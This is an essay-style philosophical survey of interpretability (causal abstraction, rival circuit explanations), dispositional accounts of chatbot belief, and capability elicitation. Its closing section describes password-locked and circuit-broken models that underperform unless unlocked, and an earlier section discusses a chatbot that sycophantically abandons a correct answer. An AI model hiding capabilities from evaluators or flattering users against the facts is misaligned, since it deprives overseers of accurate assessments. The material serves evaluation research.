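In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that running a program is trivial if it only requires that we can match a physical object's states to the program's states so that they change in step. Suppose a program only alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's temperature and the positions of its atoms are always changing slightly, so its exact state is different every minute.

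| Minute | Exact state of the rock | Matching state of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r*₁ | A |
| 2 | *r*₂ | B |
| 3 | *r*₃ | A |
| 4 | *r*₄ | B |

If we let "A" stand for "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and "B" stand for "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock goes through exactly the states of the program. We could do the same for a longer program by making a longer list. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

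The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a program specifies what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. A word processor that shows a "k" would have shown a "j" if the user had pressed that key instead. Searle's list of molecular movements covers only one history of the wall, so it gives no reason to think the wall would have behaved like WordStar if someone had "typed" something else. Implementation therefore depends partly on things that never happen, a consequence the philosopher Tim Maudlin used in an argument against computational theories of consciousness.

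Chalmers also required a program's state to have several parts, like the separate cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a different part of the physical object, and the parts must affect one another in the way the program specifies. If each state were just a single label, a fairly simple device with a clock and a dial could match far too many programs, even if the match had to include the counterfactuals.

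Chalmers's test remains a thought experiment for rocks, but researchers can carry it out on neural networks because they can change any number inside a network and run it again.

### Swapping parts of two runs

The modern version of the test uses *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changes to the network have the same effects as the matching changes to the algorithm. Written out, the condition is:

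translation of (the network's run after change *i*) = the algorithm's run after the change that matches *i*

The condition must hold for every change in a chosen set. The most common kind of change is an *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state, and pastes it into the network while it processes another input. She then makes the matching swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which they do.

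Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

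They build a small network that implements this algorithm. Call its four inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), so both output 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them outputs 1 if it doesn't. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. If *p* is the total for the first two neurons and *q* is the total for the other two, the later layers compute:

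output = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. The formula gives 0 when *p* and *q* are both 0 or both 1, and 0.01 when they differ.

To test whether the second pair of neurons represents "the second pair of inputs matches", we can run the network on the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0. Only the first pair matches, so the output is 0.01, which means no. We then run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, where both pairs match, and copy the values of the second pair of neurons from this run into the first run. The first run's output changes to 0, which means yes, although its inputs haven't changed. The algorithm's output also changes from no to yes when we change its result for the second pair of inputs from "no match" to "match".

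Networks that learn from examples are rarely this tidy. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on the task, but they could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's variables. They succeeded after *rotating* a layer, which means describing the same activations with different axes. For example, the sum of two neurons' activations might show whether a pair matches even though neither neuron does so alone. A rotation loses no information and is easy to reverse, so a researcher can convert the activations, make the swap and convert them back. This conversion is called the *alignment map*, and much depends on which alignment maps we allow.

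### Two circuits with the same outputs

Geiger and colleagues show the difficulty with two simple circuits for the same task. The comparing circuit follows the obvious algorithm. It has two variables, one for whether each pair of inputs matches, and compares them to get the answer. The copying circuit also has a variable for whether the first pair matches, but its other variable is the answer itself. The circuit computes this answer from all four inputs in one step, then copies it to the output.

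| First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Variables in the comparing circuit | Variables in the copying circuit | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes |
| Yes | No | yes, no | yes, no | no |
| No | Yes | no, yes | no, no | no |
| No | No | no, no | no, yes | yes |

The copying circuit has no variable that records whether the second pair matches. But in each circuit, every row of the table has a different combination of variable values, so we can translate either circuit's variables into the other's. The second pair matches exactly when the copying circuit's two variables have the same value.

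We can also translate changes inside one circuit into changes inside the other, though less directly. In the comparing circuit, we can fix the variable for "the second pair matches" at yes, so that the output depends only on whether the first pair matches. To get the same effect in the copying circuit, we have to rewire it so that the variable holding the answer depends only on the first pair. If we allow this translation, the copying circuit implements the comparing algorithm. Many people would insist that it doesn't, because nothing in it corresponds to a separate judgment about the second pair.

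In this case, we know both circuits' wiring, their output for each input and the effect of every change. The only open question is whether such an indirect translation is good enough, and we can't answer it by learning more about the circuits.

### Any network, any algorithm

With only a few variables, it might seem that a complicated translation could do limited harm. The theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, shows how much it can do in a large network. If we allow every reversible alignment map, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

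1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
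5. The network already gives the correct output for every input.

The proof works because an activation can be any real number, so it can encode extra information. The alignment map can give every internal state that arises in the layer its own code number and include enough information in each translated variable to identify that state. A variable labelled "the second pair matches" then also identifies everything else about the state. When a researcher replaces this variable with its value from another run, the variables' codes no longer match. Such a combination arises only when someone makes a swap, so the map can be defined to translate it back into unused activations that make the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

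A map like this passes every test, but it has to encode in advance what the algorithm would do after each swap, so the algorithm is at least as much in the map as in the network. Putnam's list of rock states had the same defect, but it left out counterfactuals, whereas this map gets all the relevant ones right.

The mathematical guarantee would matter less if nobody could find such maps, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them from examples. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on the matching task and compared three kinds of alignment map. The strictest could only pick out groups of neurons, a linear map could also rotate a layer, and a non-linear map was a reversible neural network. With linear maps, accuracy for the comparing algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer kept the two judgments in a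 usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where the network kept those judgments.

They then repeated the test on untrained networks with random weights. With the most complex map, the best of five runs reached over 80% interchange accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm chooses between the names by checking the order in which they appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm fit randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy on the swaps, even though these models can't complete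 the ordinary sentences correctly. They therefore violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result.

Even non-linear maps scored only about 50% for one matching-task algorithm, which begins by copying the first object. The researchers suspect that their map was too small to represent the solution that the theorem guarantees. The map fitted 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but could not fit 1.28 million that closely. In the Pythia experiment, maps trained on one set of names also failed on sentences with new names.

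### Many explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found thousands of them without rotating a network's activations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways. For instance, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for parts that could compute XOR.

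Méloux and colleagues imitated two common ways of explaining a network. In one, a researcher looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after she deletes the rest, then works out what each of its neurons computes. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons that feed into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

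The other approach starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. The researchers tried only two algorithms for XOR and found that both fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways, all with perfect accuracy.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number of explanations, starting from circuits | Median number of explanations, starting from algorithms |
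|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The numbers rose steeply with network size. No network had exactly one explanation when the researchers started from circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one when they started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after about four operations. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

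Not all of these explanations are real rivals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the algorithm. But a network could contain the algorithm twice, and then both explanations would be true. Cases where the same neurons seem to carry out different algorithms are harder to dismiss. The networks are also tiny, so we can't infer from them how many explanations a large language model has. Still, the researchers are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

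These results concern only how we should describe the process that leads to a network's outputs, and none of them makes the outputs indeterminate. If we give the XOR network a 1 and a 0, its weights determine what it outputs, whichever of the 45,543 explanations we prefer. Sutter and colleagues' theorem even takes the outputs as given, because the algorithm has to match them.

### Which descriptions are worth having

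One response to the theorem is to allow only linear alignment maps. The secret code needs a map that can treat every activation separately, which a linear map such as a rotation can't do. The restriction would also separate the comparing circuit from the copying circuit, since no linear formula turns the copying circuit's two variables into a verdict on the second pair. A reasonable motivation for the restriction is that each layer begins by multiplying and adding activations, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract.

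But networks don't have to store information in this way. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and others on small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector of activations and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude, and a rotation can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a non-linear variable like this playing a causal role, but a rule that allows only linear maps would miss one. Such a rule can also be too permissive, since in Sutter and colleagues' experiments linear maps sometimes matched an algorithm more accurately than the network itself performed the task. Nor does the rule help choose between the rival explanations of the XOR network, since those needed no rotation.

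Another response is to prefer simple algorithms. There is some reason to expect networks to use them, because a compact method often handles many new inputs better than a long list of memorised answers. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that, in some networks, an orderly algorithm gradually replaces memorised answers during training, around the time the network starts to do well on new examples.

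Simplicity also helps us decide whether to describe a network as making an error. Suppose a network follows the comparing algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as matching. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm with that exception built in. But we may understand it better if we say that it compares the pairs and misrepresents one of them, particularly if a larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it. The choice between addition and clipped addition is of the same kind, and simplicity is a reason to choose addition.

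However, simplicity didn't reduce the explanations of the XOR network to one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. Kripke objected more deeply to appealing to simplicity in the case of "plus". Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic wanted to know what the fact was. If nothing in the weights makes one description true and the other false, the simpler one may be more convenient without being any more correct.

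Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept very permissive translations and to separate implementation from good explanation. They point out that someone with one of Sutter and colleagues' perfect maps could control the network completely in the algorithm's terms, so if we care only about one fixed task, it is hard to say what is missing. On this view, the network implements every algorithm for the task, but most of these facts are useless because people nearly always want to know what the network will do with inputs that their first tests of the task didn't cover.

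For example, suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the pairs, she should also succeed with up and down arrows, once she can tell them apart. If she fails, we would conclude that she had learned something narrower. Geiger and colleagues cite similar work on language models by Huang and others, who used linear maps to find the variables a model uses to determine whether a price lies between two amounts. Huang and others then used these variables to predict how the model would do on variations such as prices in Turkish lira.

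This standard rules out many of the unnatural maps, but only if the new inputs are different enough. The map for random networks was 80% accurate even on examples it had not seen in training. The flaws in the maps for the language models showed up only when the inputs used unfamiliar names. Researchers have to choose which changes to test, and the right choice depends on what they want to predict.

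Two descriptions of a network that agree on every present output can still lead to different predictions about how it will learn. If the model that clips long sums has a general procedure for carrying, a little training on nine-digit numbers might also teach it to add twelve-digit numbers. If it has only patterns for particular lengths, we would expect it to need new examples for each length.

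## Do unexercised dispositions settle whether a network has beliefs or other mental states?

A model's weights might determine whether it believes that 36 plus 59 is 95, even if they don't determine which method it uses to add the numbers. On several well-known accounts of the mind, believing something consists at least partly in what one would do, including in situations that never arise. If a network's weights and background conditions determine what it would do in those situations, they may also determine what it believes.

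### Belief as a set of dispositions

In 1949, Gilbert Ryle wrote that believing the ice on a pond is dangerously thin consists in having certain tendencies. Someone who believes this tends to say so and to object when others deny it, but also to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters.

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) develops this idea with the example of a man who believes that there is beer in his fridge. The man is disposed to say that there is beer in the fridge, to look there when he wants one, to conclude that the fridge isn't empty, and to feel surprised if he opens it and finds no beer. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions the *stereotype* for the belief. A person has the belief if he matches the stereotype closely enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. If the man tells a guest that he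 has no beer, the lie doesn't count against his belief, because his wish to keep the beer explains it. Schwitzgebel calls this an *excused* deviation.

Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. The two have to be defined together because what people do depends on both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, someone who believes that it will rain won't take an umbrella if he likes getting wet.

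*Functionalism* is a broader view that defines a mental state by its causal role, which includes both what typically causes the state and what the state causes. Suppose one chatbot says a shirt is red because it has processed a photograph of the shirt, and another says so because it has a hidden instruction to call every shirt red. A functionalist could deny that the second chatbot believes the shirt is red, even if both chatbots went on to treat the shirt in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we can see dispositionalists as functionalists who count only a state's effects.

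Schwitzgebel requires the man with the beer to be disposed to *feel* surprise, while Stalnaker's definition mentions only action. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call accounts *wide* if they include dispositions to feel and *narrow* if they don't. If a language model has no conscious experience, it can't fully match Schwitzgebel's stereotype for any belief, however well it behaves, though it could still be a borderline case. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that Schwitzgebel has since proposed a separate notion for language models, "belief*", which includes dispositions to act and reason but not to feel.

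### The Valentine's Day party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have beliefs and desires on most of these accounts. Their main examples are *language agents*, which combine a language model with a program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, populated by such agents. Each agent has a file of English sentences recording its background, goals and observations. The program selects the relevant sentences and gives them to the model, which writes a plan for the day. The agent then acts on it.

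One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for an agent's believing something is having a sentence in its file that states it, and the best candidate for its desiring something is having a sentence such as "You desire that the party goes well". These sentences lead the agent to behave roughly as we would expect of someone with the belief or desire.

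| Account | What it requires | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's verdict on language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | The right dispositions to act and reason | They have beliefs and desires |
| Wide dispositionalism | Dispositions to feel as well | Borderline on Schwitzgebel's view, if they aren't conscious |
| Functionalism based on everyday ideas about the mind | States that play the roles we ordinarily expect | They have beliefs and desires |
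| Functionalism based on the science of the human mind | States that play the roles found in human psychology | Perhaps not |
| Representationalism | Inner representations with the right content and causal role | They have beliefs and desires |

*Representationalism*, which may be the most popular account among philosophers of mind, usually raises the hard question of what in someone's head represents the beer. That question is easy to answer in Smallville because the representations are written in English.

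This argument implies that the weights alone don't settle what an agent believes. Every agent in the experiment used the same language model, GPT-3.5, but their files differed, so their beliefs did too. Swapping two agents' files would swap their beliefs without changing the weights. The weights still matter because they determine what the agent does with a sentence in its file. With random weights, the sentence about the party would have no useful effect, and there would be little reason to call it a desire.

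### Is a chatbot stable enough to believe anything?

An ordinary chatbot may have no such file, so we have to look for its beliefs in its behaviour. According to *interpretationism*, a view held by Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing them to it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether chatbots meet this standard. They think producing text is rich enough action, since a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires. The more serious problem is that slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

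Some evidence does suggest lasting plans. Agents that write software break a large task into parts, test their code and try something else when a plan fails, often following a list they wrote at the start. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes there is a bug and wants to fix it. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agent's goals come from the user and that it typically starts each session with no memory of the last. They add that its tendencies come from pretraining, fine-tuning, hidden instructions and the user's requests, which may conflict. They conclude that the question remains open.

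They suggest two replies to the worry about instability. The first is that each conversation creates a different agent with its own stable goals, so a model that helps with a poem on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday is two agents. The second is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and is willing to lie to achieve it, so it says different things to different people.

### A model that gives in

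Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether glass is a liquid, and it replies that glass is a solid. The user says, "My teacher told us that it flows very slowly, which is why old windows are thicker at the bottom." The chatbot apologises and agrees that glass flows. When the user opens a new conversation and asks again, the chatbot says that glass is a solid.

The model would probably pass a simple behavioural test for believing that glass is a solid. Ward and colleagues treat a model's answers to direct questions as its beliefs, then check whether they are accurate and consistent. A model that says birds have wings and a blackbird is a bird should also say blackbirds have wings. Several models did fairly well on this test. But Ward and colleagues acknowledge that such questions give only a narrow view of a model's beliefs, and that the consistency may not carry over to other contexts. Their method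 would miss the problem with the glass unless someone included the teacher in the questions.

We could say that the model has no belief about glass and merely produces whatever answer suits the conversation. People do something similar when they nod along to a discussion of a film they haven't seen. This interpretation is plausible if the chatbot would give in as easily on any subject, and if its remarks about glass never affect anything else it does.

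Schwitzgebel would be more likely to say that the model is *in between* believing and not believing that glass is a solid. One of his examples is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no simple answer to what she really believes, and not because we know too little about her. Once we have described all her dispositions, he writes, "the case is closed." She isn't 60% confident either, since she feels sure of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning.

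A third reading is that the model has several beliefs, each confined to one context. At the start of a conversation it believes that glass is a solid, and after hearing about the teacher it believes that glass flows. Philosophers have said similar things about people such as Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but is disposed to act as though they weren't. According to a draft of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Rowbottom suggests that she alternates between two beliefs. In the published version, Schwitzgebel (2010) instead counts such people as in-between cases.

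Schwitzgebel asks those who think that Geraldine's beliefs change with the situation what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about her son. We could also ask what the model believes when nobody is using it, and this question has a better answer. Geraldine is the same person at work and at lunch, but if each conversation with the model creates a new agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, then no agent exists between conversations to have a belief.

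We could compare these readings by asking the chatbot for more help after it has given in. Suppose the user says he looks after a museum's antique windows and asks whether he should turn the panes upside down every fifty years to even them out.

| Reading | What we would expect after the model gives in |
|---|---|
| No belief | Its advice bears no steady relation to anything it has said about glass |
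| In-between belief | Some of its answers and advice fit glass being a solid, and some fit glass flowing |
| Context-bound beliefs | Its answers and advice all fit glass flowing until the conversation ends |
| One steady belief, plus a wish to please | It says that glass flows, but its advice assumes that glass is a solid |

On the last reading, the model is like the man who hides his beer, and its agreement with the user is an excused deviation. Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that to fully believe a claim, one must act on it as well as endorse it. If he is right, the advice about windows matters more than another direct question would.

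Some evidence suggests that models' statements and actions can change together. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues. Models were asked questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had to choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. At least in those cases, the shift fits context-bound beliefs better than flattery. The experiment doesn't show what a model would do about the museum's windows.

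The weights and background conditions fix all the dispositions in the table, so they could rule out some of these readings. They are less likely to settle the choice between "no belief" and "in-between belief", because a model can match a stereotype to any degree, and Schwitzgebel lets whoever is describing the model judge how close is close enough. "In-between belief" and "context-bound beliefs" may be compatible, if the first describes the model and the second describes the agents in its conversations. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account altogether. But even a critic who wanted to know what inside the model represents the glass would have to explain why the model changed its answer.

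### A machine with every answer stored

Another objection is that a system could have all the right dispositions and still have no mind. Ned Block's example is a conversation machine. In his 1981 version, programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour, and the machine looks up its replies in them. It would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster and that the intelligence behind its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

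The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of a hundred tokens, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any machine that fits in the universe and can hold an open-ended conversation must therefore work out most of its replies, so in practice the right dispositions are good evidence of intelligence. This doesn't refute Block, because he was asking what intelligence is, and an example can settle that question even if it could never exist.

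Functionalists can agree with Block, because they require inner states that cause one another in the right ways, and the machine has only a list and a search. Schwitzgebel can agree too, since the machine isn't disposed to draw private conclusions or to feel surprise. Block's example is a problem mainly for accounts that count only outward behaviour.

The size of the list matters more for real networks. A model with a trillion weights can't store 10⁴⁷⁰ replies, so it can't be Block's machine, but it may answer popular questions from memory, as Block's machine does. Training can gradually replace a network's memorised answers with a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network, studied by Nanda and colleagues, that learned a kind of clock arithmetic this way and then lost the parts that had stored the answers. In another experiment, researchers trained a network on lists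 of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The network still did equally well on those games.

These networks each did one narrow task, so they can't tell us how much a chatbot memorises, but they show that a network can both memorise and generalise. We therefore have to ask Block's question about each ability separately. A chatbot might recall the boiling point of water but work out how long a particular egg will take to boil. Weights that play no part in working out the answer about the egg don't make that answer any less intelligent, even if they hold millions of memorised facts, because Block's complaint was about how a system produces the answers it gives.

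### Machinery that never moves

Tim Maudlin's 1989 argument, by contrast, is about the unused parts. He argued against the theory that running the right program is enough to make a machine conscious. As the previous section explained, a machine runs a program only if it would have responded correctly to other inputs.

Maudlin argued against the theory that running a certain program is what makes a machine conscious. He imagined replacing a conscious machine's complicated workings with a simple device that goes through one particular run, with every step laid out in advance. The device doesn't run the program, because it couldn't handle any other input. He then attached spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. The device now runs the program, so the theory implies that it is conscious, even though the input stays the same and the spare machinery never moves. If someone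 jammed the spare machinery, the device would do exactly what it was already doing, yet the theory implies that it would stop being conscious. Maudlin thought that a machine's experience at a given time depends only on what is happening inside it at that time, so he concluded that the theory was wrong.

For example, the two tiny networks *f* and *g* from earlier have the same two neurons and differ only in the weight on the second neuron's output. When the input is 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0 in both networks. The difference in weights would affect the networks' outputs only for inputs above 1.

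Nobody thinks *f* or *g* is conscious, but large models also have idle parts. Many divide some of their weights into groups called *experts* and use only a few groups for each token. Qwen3-235B, the model that wrote about Richard Feynman, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token. If an engineer deleted the idle experts while the model was processing a token, the model would process that token in exactly the same way, but it would no longer compute the same function. Anyone who thinks a model is conscious because of the function it computes has to say whether this deletion could affect its experience.

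A defender of the theory can say yes and reject Maudlin's assumption that only present activity counts. For a functionalist, a state is a pain partly because of what it would cause, so effects that never occur can matter. This is easy to accept about fragility, but harder to believe about pain, since it implies that jamming a machine that isn't moving could end a pain.

A better reply is that Maudlin's simple device worked differently from the original machine. In the original, each step caused the next, whereas the device only went through steps that someone had laid out in advance. If consciousness depends on how the active parts affect one another, the device isn't conscious with or without its attachment. This reply still relies on counterfactuals, but only about the parts in use. It also sensibly implies that deleting Qwen3-235B's idle experts would not change the model's experience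 at that moment, if it had any, because the active weights would still work in the normal way.

Idle weights are much less of a puzzle for beliefs than for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who believes that plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. Philosophers call his belief *occurrent* when it comes to mind and *dispositional* the rest of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a network's weights store its dispositional representations, while its activations in response to a prompt are occurrent ones. An idle expert might then hold a belief as Harry does when he isn't thinking about ties. Maudlin's argument attacks one of the main reasons for thinking that a program could feel something, so it affects beliefs mainly on wide accounts, which require a model to be disposed to feel something.

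### Looking inside or watching what it does

Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to find out whether models have beliefs if representationalism is true, because researchers have complete access to a model's inner workings but only limited evidence about its behaviour. Friedman and Duede disagree, arguing that researchers can't tell which inner states are beliefs or desires without watching what the model does across many contexts.

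Much of the research they criticise uses *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. If a probe for truth succeeds, researchers may conclude that the model represents truth, and that the sentences it represents as true are its beliefs.

Friedman and Duede point out that people also *accept* claims without believing them. A lawyer may reason from the assumption that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Belief normally changes with the evidence but not with the situation, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences could pick up either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see how the model responded. The probe might also track something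 else, such as what most experts believe, which would separate the true sentences from the false ones almost as well.

They find a precedent in neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to navigate in the dark. Scientists had studied how these fish react to signals spread across the whole body, but when they watched the fish hunt, they saw that prey produce much narrower signals. They discovered that the fish have a mechanism for filtering narrow signals only when they tested such signals.

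A representationalist can accept this as good advice about evidence. Doctors may need to study symptoms to identify the germ that causes a disease, but having the disease doesn't consist in having the symptoms. Similarly, researchers may need to study behaviour to discover which inner states are beliefs, even if believing something consists in having the right inner state. Representationalists also don't ignore behaviour, since they generally require a belief to help guide what the system does. And researchers can use their probes in all the contexts that Friedman and Duede want them to study.

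If a probe still marks "glass is a solid" as true after the chatbot has told the user that glass flows, a representationalist could take this as a sign that the chatbot is only being polite. But experts also say that glass is a solid, so the probe might be tracking expert opinion rather than what the chatbot believes. To find out, researchers would have to test claims on which the chatbot has been given good evidence that the experts are wrong, and see whether it relies on the evidence or the experts when something depends on the answer.

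## Does further training reveal a capability or create it?

Evaluators who want to know what a model could do often train it a little further and test it again. If a chatbot writes malware badly, for example, they might fine-tune it on good samples and see whether it improves. But Harding and Sharadin count the improved model as a different one, so in their view its success is only indirect evidence about the original. The training might have brought out an existing skill or taught a new one.

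Aristotle drew a similar distinction in *On the Soul*. A child who has had no lessons is able to read and write in the sense that she could learn. A sleeping grammarian is able to in another sense, because he has already learned and only needs to wake up. Almost any large language model has the child's kind of ability for an enormous range of tasks, since it gained its existing abilities through training too. If evaluators counted this kind of ability, they would have to report that most models can do most things.

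Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. But they think that if a model learns a task with very little computing power compared with its original training, the original model could probably do the task already. They suggest that the computing power needed to elicit a capability might measure how hard it is to elicit.

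We often judge whether a person is recovering a skill or learning it for the first time by how long it takes. A woman who spoke fluent French at twenty might get it back at fifty in a few weeks in Paris, while her husband, who never studied it, would need years. This works because we know roughly how long it takes an adult to learn French, but nobody knows how long a particular network should take to learn to write malware from nothing.

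### Models with a password

To find out how quickly hidden capabilities come back, researchers need models known to have them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say that a model *possesses* a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For a test of translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but she doesn't know which one.

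Researchers trained password-locked models to imitate a much weaker model whenever the prompt lacked the password. The password contains no information about how to solve a problem, so a model that solves the problem when given the password must have the skill in its weights. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the model without the password.

They did this with models of about 7 billion weights, on programming problems, maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. With enough examples, the models performed almost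 as well as they did with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code.

When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, however many examples they were trained on. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model by training it on examples from a weaker one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

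Evaluators who have no good examples but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It worked much less well on maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were hardly any successes to reward. It failed completely when the researchers had trained the model to produce random tokens without the password.

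On two of the four tasks, a little fine-tuning on the *weak* model's answers slightly raised the locked model's score. This is hard to explain as teaching, because the locked model was already imitating those answers and could hardly have learned from them how to do better. The effect was small, and Greenblatt and colleagues treat it as a quirk of how they locked the models.

A lock added after pretraining might be unusually shallow. To test this, the researchers trained very small models on a toy task, applying simple functions to four digits, and gave some of them the lock from the start. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned the task before being locked, but the number was still small.

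In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations. They tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which developers train to scramble their own processing of a chosen subject. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning, though Le and colleagues have since unlocked such models by setting activations directly, without changing the weights.

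Prompting may have succeeded on multiple-choice questions mainly because the locks were weak. Le and colleagues cite work showing that earlier locks resist clever prompts only weakly, and Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to make theirs resist jailbreaks.

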